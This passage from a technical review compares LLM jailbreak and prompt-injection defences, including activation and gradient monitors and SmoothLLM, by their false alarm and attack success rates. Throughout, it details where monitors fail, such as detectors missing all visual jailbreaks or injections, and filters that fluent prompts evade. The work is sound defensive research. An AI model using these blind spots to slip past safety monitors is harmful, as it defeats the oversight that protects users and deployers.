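| Phi-3.5 | 0.5% | 10.7% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 | 6.0% | 0% | 23.2% | 29.3% |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.2% | 0% | 60.1% | 71.8% |

On text, SALLIE with Phi-3.5 flagged three of 600 harmless inputs. For the invented model with 80% accuracy, blocking inputs at that rate would lower accuracy by 0.4 points. On images, the same monitor would lower it by 8.5 points, more than twice the 4-point loss from the transformation. With Gemma-3, the loss would be 4.8 points on text, with no measured loss on images.

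A rate of zero in a sample of 460 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. It may also come from a monitor that rarely raises an alarm. SALLIE with SmolVLM2 flagged only one of 1,060 harmless inputs, but it missed 65% of the attacks, including every visual jailbreak. Azov and colleagues also made a set of 140 images by typesetting prompt injections as pictures. SALLIE missed all of them with Gemma-3 but caught all of them with Phi-3.5.

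The false alarms on Phi-3.5 were concentrated in one benchmark, much as Fomin's were in the Enron emails. SALLIE flagged 37% of the harmless inputs from LLaVA-Bench, compared with 5% and 9% from two other image benchmarks. LLaVA-Bench supplied 60 of the 460 harmless image questions but 22 of the 49 false alarms. The 37% is imprecise because it comes from so few prompts, but a deployer whose traffic resembled LLaVA-Bench would probably find the monitor unusable at this setting.

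SALLIE's results on Gemma-3 also changed considerably between the two versions of the paper. The share of harmless texts it flagged fell from about 10% to 6%, and the share of harmless images fell from 5% to 0%. The share of all attacks it missed rose from 14% to 26%, and the share of typeset injections it missed rose from 1% to 100%. Both versions used the same test sources and sizes, so a monitor's error rates can depend heavily on how its builders configure it, even when the underlying model stays the same.

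### Why the 0.1% limit did not hold

SALLIE's false positive rate was more than 100 times the limit used in validation on harmless images with Phi-3.5, and 60 times the limit on harmless text with Gemma-3. Azov and colleagues say the limit was a rule for choosing settings and guarantees nothing about other inputs.

The composition of the validation set probably explains much of the gap. It contained 14,292 harmless texts, and 98% of them were exam questions from the benchmark MMLU. Its 1,000 harmless images came from a single collection. The test used passages, general questions and hotel reviews for text, and several other benchmarks for images. A threshold that rarely flags exam questions may flag hotel reviews more often, or less. (SALLIE flagged almost none of the hotel reviews with either Phi-3.5 or Gemma-3.)

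The other 250 harmless validation texts came from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. The programmer's request is of this kind. A limit of 0.1% allows 14 false alarms among the 14,292 texts, and all 14 could fall on XSTest. That would be 5.6% of the requests that a poorly built monitor is most likely to flag by mistake. None of the three harmless text sources in the final test was built to contain such requests, so the 0.5% on Phi-3.5 may underestimate the false alarm rate for a service that often receives them.

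More tuning also increased false alarms in one important case, SALLIE on Phi-3.5. Threshold-only calibration flagged none of the 460 harmless images and missed only 2.5% of the malicious ones. Full calibration caught the remaining 16 attacks but flagged 49 harmless images. It chose from more combinations of settings but had very little information to choose on, because with a limit of 0.1% on 1,000 harmless images, a single false alarm could separate an acceptable combination from an unacceptable one.

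Over text and images together on Phi-3.5, full calibration raised 52 false alarms and threshold-only calibration raised three. Their F1 scores are similar. F1, the score that Azov and colleagues emphasise, combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It is 0.87 for full calibration, and the paper's counts imply 0.85 for threshold-only calibration.

F1 hides this difference because about 60% of the test inputs were attacks. Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, with the same mixture of text and images as the test. Full calibration would catch about 80 attacks and block 4,900 harmless inputs, while threshold-only calibration would catch about 74 attacks and block 280 harmless inputs. Most deployers would presumably accept missing six more attacks to avoid blocking about 4,600 harmless inputs. In the later abstract, the overall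 score for Phi-3.5 comes from full calibration and the image score from threshold-only calibration, but a deployer would have to choose one method before seeing any test results.

Azov and colleagues also tested the shared settings on Gemma-4, which they had not used to choose those settings. After they tuned only the threshold, SALLIE flagged 2.3% of harmless texts and 0.7% of harmless images, and missed 33% of text attacks and 3.6% of image attacks. The choice of layers and neighbours therefore seems to carry over to at least one new model. However, the false positive rate was 23 times the validation limit on text and also exceeded the limit on images.

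### Other detectors in the same test

Azov and colleagues ran several earlier detectors on the same inputs. One of them, *JailGuard* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023), changes the input, but only as a test. It detects attacks by comparing the answers a model gives to mutated versions of a prompt.

Three other defences read activations. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to detect jailbreaks of vision-language models. *EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024) compares a prompt's activations with the average activations of harmless prompts and of harmful prompts that the model refused. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear probe at a single layer to find instructions hidden in outside material. EEG-Defender and PIShield work only on text, so when an input included an image, they received only its text.

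| Detector | FPR, text | FPR, images | Attacks missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5, full calibration | 0.5% | 10.7% | 20% |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3, full calibration | 6.0% | 0% | 26% |
| JailGuard | 8% | 13% | 54% |
| HiddenDetect | 2% | 0% | 69% |
| EEG-Defender | 77% | 53% | 43% |
| PIShield | 100% | 100% | 9% |

Two of the activation monitors raised far more false alarms than JailGuard, so reading activations does not by itself keep false alarms low. PIShield even flagged harmless inputs more often than attacks. HiddenDetect raised few false alarms, but it missed 94% of the malicious images, including all 200 visual jailbreaks, the kind of attack its designers built it to detect.

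JailGuard did worse in every column than SALLIE did on Phi-3.5. The comparison isn't quite even, because Azov and colleagues left JailGuard's threshold at the default and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a different model from those that SALLIE read. JailGuard missed 12% of the text jailbreaks but between 71% and 93% of the injections hidden in text, depending on the source. When the model follows an injection in every mutated version of the input, its answers are similar, which may be why a detector that looks for differences misses the attack.

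PIShield's 100% false positive rate in the SALLIE test is hard to reconcile with its designers' results. Zou and colleagues report that it missed 1.4% of injections and flagged 0.5% of harmless texts on average. They report that it flagged 0% of harmless texts from Dolly and BoolQ, two of the three text sources in the SALLIE test.

The difference probably comes from the training data. Zou and colleagues trained their probe on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction. Azov and colleagues refitted it on their own validation set, whose malicious texts were all jailbreaks. The probe was meant to detect instructions hidden in text, but it was refitted without any textual examples of them, so it learned mainly to tell exam questions from jailbreaks. SALLIE's own library, by contrast, included 10,000 textual injections from the PIShield collection.

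Two other choices may have made this worse. The refitted probe read layer 1, although Zou and colleagues had found that intermediate and later layers work best. Its threshold for text was also lowered from 0.5 to 0.047, so it flagged any text with an estimated attack probability of about 5% or more. At this threshold, the probe met the 0.1% limit on the validation set but flagged every harmless text in the test.

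EEG-Defender also did much better in its designers' own tests. EEG stands for early exit generation, because the defence can stop the model before it writes anything. It reads the activations at the first 24 of 32 layers, counts the layers where the prompt is closer to the average for harmful prompts than to the average for harmless ones, and refuses if the count exceeds a limit. Zhao and colleagues report that it reduced the average attack success rate on Vicuna from 87.3% to 8.4%. The share of 300 harmless prompts that Vicuna answered fell from 95.67% to 89%, a relative loss of 7%. On Llama-2, attack success fell from 27.1% to 5.7%, and the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 94.33% to 92.33%, a relative loss of 2%.

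For these tests, Zhao and colleagues calculated the averages from prompts that real users sent to an online demonstration of Vicuna. Azov and colleagues used their validation set, so their harmless average for text came mostly from exam questions. They also replaced the count with an average difference in distance, and their rule set the threshold slightly below zero. An input could therefore raise an alarm even when it was somewhat closer to the harmless average than to the malicious one. This raised few false alarms on exam questions, which lie close to that harmless average, but it flagged 77% of the other harmless texts.

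The figures for PIShield and EEG-Defender in this test are therefore poor evidence of how the two would perform with suitable training data. They are more useful for judging what happens when a deployer fits a monitor to the wrong traffic.

RCS-KCD, the earlier method closest to SALLIE, allows a more even comparison. It also looks for near neighbours among stored activations, but it first trains a small network to separate harmless and malicious examples, and it uses only one layer. Azov and colleagues gave it the same activations, training data and validation limit as SALLIE. On Phi-3.5 it flagged 32% of harmless texts and 9% of harmless images, averaged over three training runs. On Gemma-3 it flagged 4% of harmless texts and 34% of harmless images.

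RCS-KCD caught more attacks on Phi-3.5, so its balanced accuracy was almost the same as SALLIE's (0.871 against 0.875). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs let through. On Gemma-3, RCS-KCD scored lower, at 0.800 against about 0.854. Its results there also depended heavily on chance in training. Two runs reached an F1 of 0.88 or 0.89, but the third reached only 0.65. When Azov and colleagues set the thresholds by RCS-KCD's original rule, which does not cap false alarms, the method flagged more than 90% of harmless images on both models.

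The detector with the lowest error rates in the whole test needs no access to activations. Azov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, whether each input contained an attack. It missed 13% of the attacks and raised almost no false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, used the same way, also raised almost none but missed 30%. Both detectors leave the protected model's input unchanged. SALLIE did better than GPT-4.1 Mini on images, at least with Phi-3.5, and it doesn't need a second model to write out a verdict.

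### Time and memory

SALLIE is slower than a linear probe, because it has to search its library at every layer in the range. For an input of 1,000 tokens, Azov and colleagues measured the following times in milliseconds:

| Model | Forward pass | Search, text | Search, images | Total, text | Total, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 174 | 43 | 1,024 | 217 | 1,198 |
| Phi-3.5 | 292 | 420 | 1,743 | 712 | 2,035 |
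| SmolVLM2 | 216 | 44 | 322 | 260 | 538 |

If SALLIE reads the same model it protects, the deployer has to run the forward pass anyway, so only the search adds time. Protecting a closed model requires running a second model for SALLIE to read, so both the forward pass and the search add time. The totals for images are too low in either case because they leave out the time the model takes to encode the image.

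The image searches are slow because these settings use uncompressed activations. Each stored example has 3,072 numbers per layer on Phi-3.5, so comparing an input with all 64,000 examples takes nearly 200 million multiplications at every layer. The library for Gemma-3 takes up 10.7 gigabytes, almost all of it for images. Azov and colleagues found that compressing each set of activations to 64 numbers gave nearly the same results in validation and reduced the image portion of the library from 10.4 gigabytes to about 0.3. An approximate search would save more time.

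HiddenDetect took about 77 milliseconds on text and 420 on images, less than SALLIE in every case. JailGuard would normally take far longer because it generates eight extra answers per input. But Azov and colleagues warn that the timings come from different computing environments, so small differences between them mean little.

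## Both kinds of defence tested on the same models

The tests of SALLIE compared detectors with one another and never graded a model's answers to harmless requests. Two larger studies used the same models to test both defences that alter the prompt and detectors that read a model's internals, and one also graded the answers. Neither study included an activation monitor, because their internal detectors read gradients, which require an extra calculation. But like activation monitors, these detectors leave the prompt and the model unchanged, so in theory they should preserve the quality of answers just as well.

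### Eleven models and nine defences

Hong and colleagues tested nine defences against 20 jailbreak attacks on 11 models. For six of the models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, they could see only the inputs and outputs (black-box access). The other five were small open models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose internals they could also inspect (white-box access). Four defences need white-box access, so they ran only on the small models.

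The attacks used 100 harmful requests: 50 that undefended models usually answer without any jailbreak, and 50 that they answer less often. Attacks that search for a working prompt ran against the defended model, so they could adapt to the defence. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each output was harmful.

Each model answered 300 harmless prompts with and without each defence, as a test of performance. Fifty were multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 50 were from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Another 100 were written tasks from FollowBench, which sets several constraints in each prompt and scores the average share that an answer meets. The last 100 came from IFEval, which sets instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and scores the share that the model follows.

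The first table covers the black-box models. Without a defence, they gave harmful answers to 26.5% of attacks and got 89.2% of the multiple-choice questions right. All figures are in percentage points.

| Defence | Fall in ASR | Multiple choice | FollowBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 23.8 | −60.6 | −71.5 | −54.1 |
| Back-translation | 22.0 | −78.5 | −51.9 | −60.0 |
| Input filter | 16.8 | −69.0 | −86.1 | −62.6 |
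| JailGuard | 10.0 | −18.2 | −30.8 | −12.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 3.8 | −2.8 | −5.9 | −9.7 |

The white-box models started from an attack success rate (ASR) of about 38% and a multiple-choice accuracy of 73.8%.

| Defence | Fall in ASR | Multiple choice | FollowBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 35.4 | −34.0 | −56.7 | −32.5 |
| PrimeGuard | 31.0 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −9.9 |
| Input filter | 30.5 | −55.2 | −73.1 | −45.6 |
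| Back-translation | 27.7 | −58.7 | −47.6 | −39.2 |
| JailGuard | 20.3 | −11.0 | −21.0 | −19.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 7.2 | +1.4 | −13.0 | −13.9 |
| Perplexity filter | 2.7 | −0.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| GradSafe | 1.3 | −3.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| RPO | −3.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −7.2 |

GradSafe is the gradient detector. PrimeGuard assesses the intent and risk of a request and routes it accordingly. RPO adds safety text to the prompt, which is tuned by an automatic search. According to the main judge, RPO made the models slightly less safe, though a second judge found no clear effect.

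The perplexity filter is meant to catch text to which a language model assigns low probability. This version screens answers instead of the usual prompts. It takes five candidate answers, picks the one with the lowest average loss per token, and refuses if that loss is above 0.5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 61% (e^−0.5).

The two detectors, the perplexity filter and GradSafe, barely changed the quality of written answers, while two transformations, SmoothLLM and back-translation, made them worse. This only partly supports the claim that detectors preserve performance and transformations don't, because the two detectors also stopped very few attacks, and some of the largest losses seem to come from how Hong and colleagues implemented the defences.

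### Blocked requests and damaged answers

Hong and colleagues also used a model to judge how many harmless prompts each defence caused to be refused. Their figures allow a test of the loss formula for monitors. If a defence lowers multiple-choice accuracy only by blocking requests, the drop should equal the rise in the refusal rate multiplied by the undefended accuracy.

| Defence | Models | Rise in refusals | Loss that blocking explains | Measured loss |
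|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Black-box | 68.0 | 60.7 | 60.6 |
| Output filter | White-box | 46.8 | 34.5 | 34.0 |
| JailGuard | Black-box | 20.0 | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| JailGuard | White-box | 15.8 | 11.7 | 11.0 |
| SmoothLLM | Black-box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Input filter | Black-box | 15.0 | 13.4 | 69.0 |
| Back-translation | Black-box | 5.3 | 4.7 | 78.5 |

The formula is accurate to within a point for the output filter and JailGuard, so these two seem to block questions regardless of whether the model would have answered them correctly. JailGuard changes the prompt only to test it, and the result suggests that the answers it lets through are as good as they would be without it.

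On written tasks, JailGuard raised refusals by 26.4 points on the black-box models and 34.4 points on the white-box models. Both increases were larger than on multiple-choice tasks. This is to be expected from a detector that compares answers, because two good essays differ more than two correct multiple-choice answers.

The other three defences lost more accuracy than refusals can explain, so they must have damaged answers. SmoothLLM did this by adding random typos. Hong and colleagues built both filters around a check for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and the input filter's code has an odd rule that replaces the whole prompt with "[REDACTED]" when the check finds no such phrase. Hardly any ordinary question contains one, so the model often received no question to answer.

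The output filter uses the same check and replaces any answer that lacks a refusal phrase with a refusal. Some correct answers survived, presumably because the phrase list also includes common wording such as "is not". Hong and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that either filter may block text containing none of its listed keywords. The two filters are therefore poor evidence about keyword filters in general. The output filter's large fall in ASR is unsurprising, since it lets through little except refusals.

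### Back-translation's 78.5 points

In the back-translation algorithm that Wang, Bai and colleagues published, the user receives either a refusal or the model's original answer, so the defence can lower accuracy by at most one point for each additional point of refusals. On the black-box models, refusals rose by 5.3 points, yet accuracy fell by 78.5 points.

The settings Hong and colleagues list suggest a cause. Their version of back-translation "returns transformed response when configured". If they had turned this option on, the user would have received the model's answer to the guessed request instead of its answer to the original prompt.

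When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", a second model guesses what request could have led to "B", and the first model then answers the guess. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped to 10.7%, lower than random guessing would normally give. A long written answer contains much more information about the request, so the guess should be better. The loss was indeed smaller on written tasks, at 51.9 points on FollowBench and 60.0 on IFEval.

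This explanation fits the figures well, but Hong and colleagues don't confirm it. Another difference from the original is less likely to matter. Wang, Bai and colleagues skip the test when the guessed request doesn't fit the answer, but they tried this only on open models, where they could read the token probabilities. Without that check, a bad guess leads to a wrongful refusal, but those were not the main problem here.

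The 78.5-point loss probably comes from this implementation, and it doesn't contradict the original finding that back-translation has little effect on harmless prompts. The 22-point fall in ASR may be more reliable, because in either version an attack fails if the model refuses the guessed request.

### Multiple choice and written answers

With SmoothLLM, the white-box models' scores fell by 13.0 points on FollowBench and 13.9 on IFEval. Their multiple-choice accuracy rose by 1.4 points, or seven answers out of 500, which is probably chance.

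A model can answer a multiple-choice question despite many typos, because it only needs to recognise the subject and pick a letter, and the options provide clues. A written task with a word limit, a required format and a forbidden word can go wrong if the model misreads any one of them, and the whole answer has to be good. PrimeGuard and RPO show smaller versions of the same gap. PrimeGuard lowered scores by 4.0 points on multiple choice but 11.7 on FollowBench, and RPO lowered them by 1.8 points on multiple choice but 7.2 on IFEval.

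The multiple-choice results also suggest that newer models lose less accuracy to typos. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM removed almost half of Llama-2's advantage over guessing on PIQA when it changed 5% of characters. Hong and colleagues changed 10% and saw almost no loss, though on different multiple-choice questions.

On the black-box models, SmoothLLM lowers the multiple-choice score by 2.8 points, which gives a break-even false positive rate (FPR) of 2.8 / 89.2, or about 3.1%. A monitor that blocks more than that share of harmless requests lowers performance more than SmoothLLM does by this measure. Fomin's probe would lower it slightly more than SmoothLLM at its higher threshold, where it flags 3.7% of harmless prompts, and about twice as much as SmoothLLM at its lower threshold, where it flags 6.8%.

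The break-even rate is higher on written tasks. It can't be lower than the loss itself, because an undefended score can't exceed 100%, so it is at least 5.9% on FollowBench and 9.7% on IFEval. A monitor with an FPR of 5% would therefore look worse than SmoothLLM on multiple-choice tests but better on written tasks. The written results deserve more weight because most people use chatbots for something closer to those tasks.

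These rates are rough. The 2.8 points amount to 17 answers out of 600, from only 100 different questions. A few more or fewer such answers could easily move the break-even rate by a percentage point or two.

The break-even rate also leaves out how well each defence stops attacks. SmoothLLM stopped only about one in seven of the attacks that succeeded against undefended black-box models (3.8 / 26.5), while Fomin's probe flagged 59.5% of jailbreaks at its higher threshold. The gap is large, although the two figures come from different attacks and some of the jailbreaks the probe flagged would have failed anyway.

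Some of SmoothLLM's protection may come from the damage it does to a model's understanding. Many of the attacks hide a request in code, reversed words or pictures made of letters, and a model has to decode it before it can answer. Small models often fail at this. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the harmful requests when they were stated plainly, but only to 24.8% on average when a black-box attack disguised them. SmoothLLM's random typos make the decoding harder, which may account for part of the drop in harmful answers.

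### How GradSafe works

Developers train a model by calculating a loss, which is higher when the model gives the desired output a lower probability. They then calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and use it to adjust the weights. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same calculation to detect jailbreaks, without adjusting the weights.

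Their method assumes that the model begins its answer with "Sure". They observed that for harmful prompts, the gradient of the loss for this answer follows a similar pattern in certain parts of the model, and that harmless prompts give different patterns. The detector works as follows:

1. Pair two harmful and two harmless reference prompts with the answer "Sure", and calculate the gradient for each pair.
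2. Cut the gradient into slices, one for each row and column of the model's weight matrices. Llama-2-7B has about 2.5 million of them.
3. Average the two harmful gradients in each slice to get a reference pattern.
4. Keep the slices where harmful prompts match the reference much better than harmless ones do. About 200,000 slices remain.
5. For a new prompt, calculate the gradient with "Sure" and compare it with the reference in each remaining slice. Raise an alarm if the average similarity exceeds 0.25.

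In symbols, with S for the set of remaining slices, g_s(x) for the new prompt's gradient in slice s, and r_s for the reference:

score(x) = (1 / |S|) × Σ cos(g_s(x), r_s), summed over the slices s in S

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In step 4, a slice qualifies if the average similarity is more than 1 higher for the harmful prompts than for the harmless ones.

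Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and their 200 unsafe counterparts. The reported precision and recall imply that it caught 190 of the unsafe prompts and flagged about 32 of the safe ones, a false positive rate of 13%. That rate is high, but these harmless prompts are the hardest to classify, such as a request to kill a child process. When Xie and colleagues asked the same Llama-2 model whether each prompt was safe, it wrongly flagged about 191 of the 250 safe ones. The gradient evidently contains information that the model doesn't use well when it answers in words.

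On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, GradSafe caught two thirds of the unsafe prompts. About a quarter of the prompts it flagged were safe.

An activation monitor needs less computation and memory than a gradient-based one because the model computes its activations anyway while reading the prompt. A gradient requires a second calculation, which starts from the loss and runs backwards through the layers. This produces up to one number per weight, so for a model with eight billion weights, at two bytes per number, it could take 16 gigabytes of extra memory. An activation monitor can also follow the real answer as the model writes it, whereas GradSafe's gradient depends on an answer that the model hasn't given.

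Gradients and activations are related, because calculating a weight matrix's gradient requires the activations that enter it. But GradSafe used four examples, so a weak result for it doesn't mean that a probe trained on activations from thousands of examples would also be weak.

### Why GradSafe did so little

GradSafe lowered the ASR by only 1.3 points in the tests by Hong and colleagues. One likely reason is that they tested five models, none of them Llama-2, but kept the threshold of 0.25 that Xie and colleagues had used with Llama-2-7B. If a new model's gradients match the reference less closely, its scores rarely reach 0.25, and the detector flags few attacks or harmless prompts.

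PrimeGuard lowered performance by 4.0 to 11.7 points, more than GradSafe did, but it cut the ASR from 37.9% to 6.9%. Many deployers would prefer it to a detector that doesn't lower performance but leaves the ASR at 36.8%. A fairer comparison would lower GradSafe's threshold until it stopped as many attacks as SmoothLLM, then count the harmless prompts it blocks.

There are also signs that the implementation did more than block prompts. Hong and colleagues compared the outputs for each prompt with and without a defence. With GradSafe, the output changed from safe to harmful for 9.5% of attack attempts and 6.6% of harmful requests sent without an attack. A detector that either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged can't cause this. The judge's inconsistency can explain some of these changes, but the corresponding figures for the perplexity filter were only 0.7% and 0.2%.

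The ASR fell by 1.3 points overall even though 9.5% of attempts became harmful, so about 10.8% must have become safe. The most likely explanation for changes in both directions is that the models answered somewhat differently when GradSafe was running, perhaps because the code formatted the prompt differently.

The same problem may explain the 3.0-point loss on multiple choice. Refusals rose by only 0.6 points, which accounts for 0.4 points of the loss. The other 2.6 points are about 13 answers out of 500, so they could also be partly due to chance. Hong and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.2 points for GradSafe's fall in ASR, but this covers only the choice of prompts, not errors in the implementation.

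Their timings are also hard to interpret. A run took 12.1 seconds with GradSafe and 104.4 seconds with SmoothLLM, which ran ten copies of each prompt. These are total times, not added delays, and the SmoothLLM figure appears to include the black-box models, on which GradSafe didn't run.

### Thirteen guardrails and their false alarms

Wang, Ji and colleagues compared 13 versions of nine guardrails on two open models, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, using nine kinds of attack. Only SmoothLLM altered the prompt. GradSafe and Gradient Cuff read gradients, and the rest read only text. Gradient Cuff measures how sharply the model's tendency to refuse shifts when the prompt is changed slightly, and flags the prompt if the shift is too sharp.

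They measured performance only by the FPR, on 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that look toxic. The table includes two text-based defences for comparison: a perplexity filter that screens prompts, and GuardReasoner, a separate language model that reasons about each prompt before giving a verdict. The FPRs are ranges because they are calculated from rescaled scores.

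| Defence | ASR, Llama-3 | ASR, Vicuna | Attacks flagged, Llama-3 | Attacks flagged, Vicuna | FPR, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 62.3% | | | |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% | 51.0% | 15.1% | 11–13% |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 63.9% | 36.0% | 0.5% | 3–6% |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 41.1% | 73.1% | 42.8% | 10–12% |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 57.0% | 4.2% | 10.7% | 0–3% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 15.6% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 10–12% |

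GradSafe again did little harm but gave little protection. On Llama-3 it lowered the ASR by 1.3 points, the same as in the other study. On Vicuna it flagged one attack in 200 and gave no protection. In Wang, Ji and colleagues' results, Vicuna's undefended ASR averages 62.3% across the nine attacks. They list it as 64.9%, which would make GradSafe look slightly helpful.

The Llama-3 result is more surprising, because GradSafe flagged more than a third of the attacks on that model. If it had flagged successful and unsuccessful attacks at the same rate, the ASR would have dropped to about 15%. But the ASR hardly changed, so GradSafe must have flagged mostly attacks that Llama-3 would have refused anyway. This makes some sense, because GradSafe relies on the model's own response to harmful requests. A monitor can therefore flag a large share of attacks while adding much less protection than that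 share suggests.

Gradient Cuff protected much better, but its false positive rate on AlpacaEval's harmless prompts was 8.3%, the highest of all the guardrails, including SmoothLLM.

The perplexity filter did much better against optimised nonsense strings than its averages suggest, cutting the success rate of these attacks on Vicuna from 89% to 3%. It flagged no other kind of attack on either model. A deployer worried mainly about nonsense strings could get good protection from it with almost no loss of performance, but attackers can easily switch to fluent prompts.

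The reported rise in Llama-3's average attack success rate (ASR) under SmoothLLM comes entirely from ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns. ActorAttack's ASR rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. On both models, SmoothLLM's ASR for this attack equals the share of attacks that got past the defence, so one figure may have been entered twice. With ActorAttack excluded, SmoothLLM lowered the average ASR from 23.8% to 23.0% on Llama-3 and from 67.1% to 49.4% on Vicuna.

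The internal detectors had no consistent advantage in time or memory either. SmoothLLM needed no extra memory, because it reuses the model it protects, and Gradient Cuff needed almost none. GradSafe needed more extra memory than several guardrails that load a separate language model. Gradient Cuff was one of the slowest defences, while GradSafe was slightly faster than SmoothLLM. A linear probe avoids the backward calculation, so these results are not evidence against it.

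### What the false positive rate leaves out

By FPR alone, SmoothLLM and Gradient Cuff look about equally costly on OR-Bench. But Gradient Cuff leaves the prompts it doesn't block unchanged, and SmoothLLM adds typos to them. A full account of SmoothLLM's cost needs two terms:

L = P(blocked) × (average loss when blocked) + P(answered) × (average loss when answered)

The FPR measures only P(blocked). The second term is zero for a detector that only blocks, but it may be the larger term for a defence that transforms the input.

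Suppose that Gradient Cuff and SmoothLLM both have an FPR of 11%, so each blocks 11% of harmless questions, and that the invented model gets 80% of these questions right without a defence. Gradient Cuff lowers the model's score by 8.8 points. If SmoothLLM also lowers the average score on the remaining 89% of questions by 5 points, the model loses another 4.5 points that the FPR doesn't measure, or 13.3 in total.

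In Hong and colleagues' benign tests on the black-box models, SmoothLLM raised refusals on written tasks by only 0.4 points but lowered the IFEval score by 9.7. Back-translation, as they ran it, raised refusals by 2.6 points and lowered the IFEval score by 60.0. If they had measured only refusals, as Wang, Ji and colleagues did, both defences would have looked almost harmless.

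## Research monitors that only read activations, and systems that also change them

The internal detectors in the last two studies read gradients. Other researchers have tested detectors that read activations, and several report how often their detector blocks harmless requests. Some defences also change the activations they read, which can worsen answers to harmless requests even when they block nothing.

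### AlignTree and SmoothLLM on the same questions

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, combine two signals. The first is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts:

r = (average on harmful prompts) − (average on harmless prompts)

They calculate r at many layers and token positions and keep the version that best controls refusals. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less. AlignTree only measures how far a prompt's activations h point in this direction:

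refusal activation = (h · r) / |r|

It does this at the last token in every layer, which gives 32 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B.

The second signal comes from support vector machines, classifiers that can separate two groups with a curved boundary. Goren and colleagues train one for each layer at each of eight token positions, 256 in all for Llama-3.1-8B, and keep the 16 most accurate. A random forest of 50 small decision trees then combines the 48 numbers into one score. AlignTree blocks the prompt if the score passes a threshold, which the researchers chose mainly to avoid false alarms.

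AlignTree needed both signals on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Without a defence, the model complied with 91% of a set of requests for malware. A forest using only the refusal direction reduced this to 89%, one using only the support vector machines reduced it to 33%, and the full AlignTree, which uses both, reduced it to 4%.

The table shows results averaged over four sets of attacks and four harmless question-answering benchmarks. Self-defence prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is harmful. All figures are percentages.

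| Defence | ASR: Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Harmless questions refused: Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 16.5 | 29.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Self-defence | 20.5 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 22.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 53.3 | 14.5 | 31.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| AlignTree | 12.8 | 8.0 | 15.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Neither AlignTree nor SmoothLLM added any refusals, so by this measure neither reduced performance. But one of the four benchmarks is PIQA, on which SmoothLLM sharply lowered Llama-2's accuracy in tests by Robey and colleagues. Goren and colleagues report refusals but not accuracy, so their results would not show a similar loss. The missing accuracy figures matter much less for AlignTree, which only reads activations.

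The refusal rates of zero are also imprecise. The timing runs used 100 prompts per task, and if the refusal tests did too, the true rate could be up to about 3%. The questions were also easy for a monitor to recognise as safe, because they test everyday and scientific knowledge and few of them sound dangerous.

AlignTree's protection varied by attack. Two of the four sets, PAIR and AutoDAN, contained the same kinds of jailbreak as the forest's training data, but different prompts. On a set of prompt injections, which the training data did not include, attack success fell from 43% to 18% on Llama but only from 50% to 41% on Qwen.

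Llama took about 22 seconds on 100 PIQA questions with AlignTree and 407 with SmoothLLM. Goren and colleagues call AlignTree's added time negligible in their results but "non-negligible" in their conclusion. Curved-boundary classifiers need more computation than a linear probe because they compare each new input with stored training examples.

### Watching the answer as the model writes it

A jailbreak can disguise a harmful request, but a useful answer has to contain the harmful content. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, therefore monitor the model's activations while it writes. They first fit two regions to the activations from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. The monitor then works as follows:

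1. At each new token, read the activations at eight layers.
2. At each layer, measure the distance to the centre of the harmless region and to the centre of the harmful region. The risk is the first distance minus the second.
3. Average the risk over the eight layers and recent tokens.
4. If it stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, pause and have a judge model read the answer so far. In the main tests, the protected model is its own judge.
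5. Stop the answer if the judge finds it unsafe. Otherwise, reset the risk to zero and continue.

They use the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where the examples normally vary little.

TrajGuard reduced the average success rate of 12 kinds of attack on Vicuna-7B from 75% to 5%. It usually intervened after 18 to 33 tokens, but took 86 on average for one kind of attack. Users who are shown answers word by word would therefore see the beginning of a harmful one.

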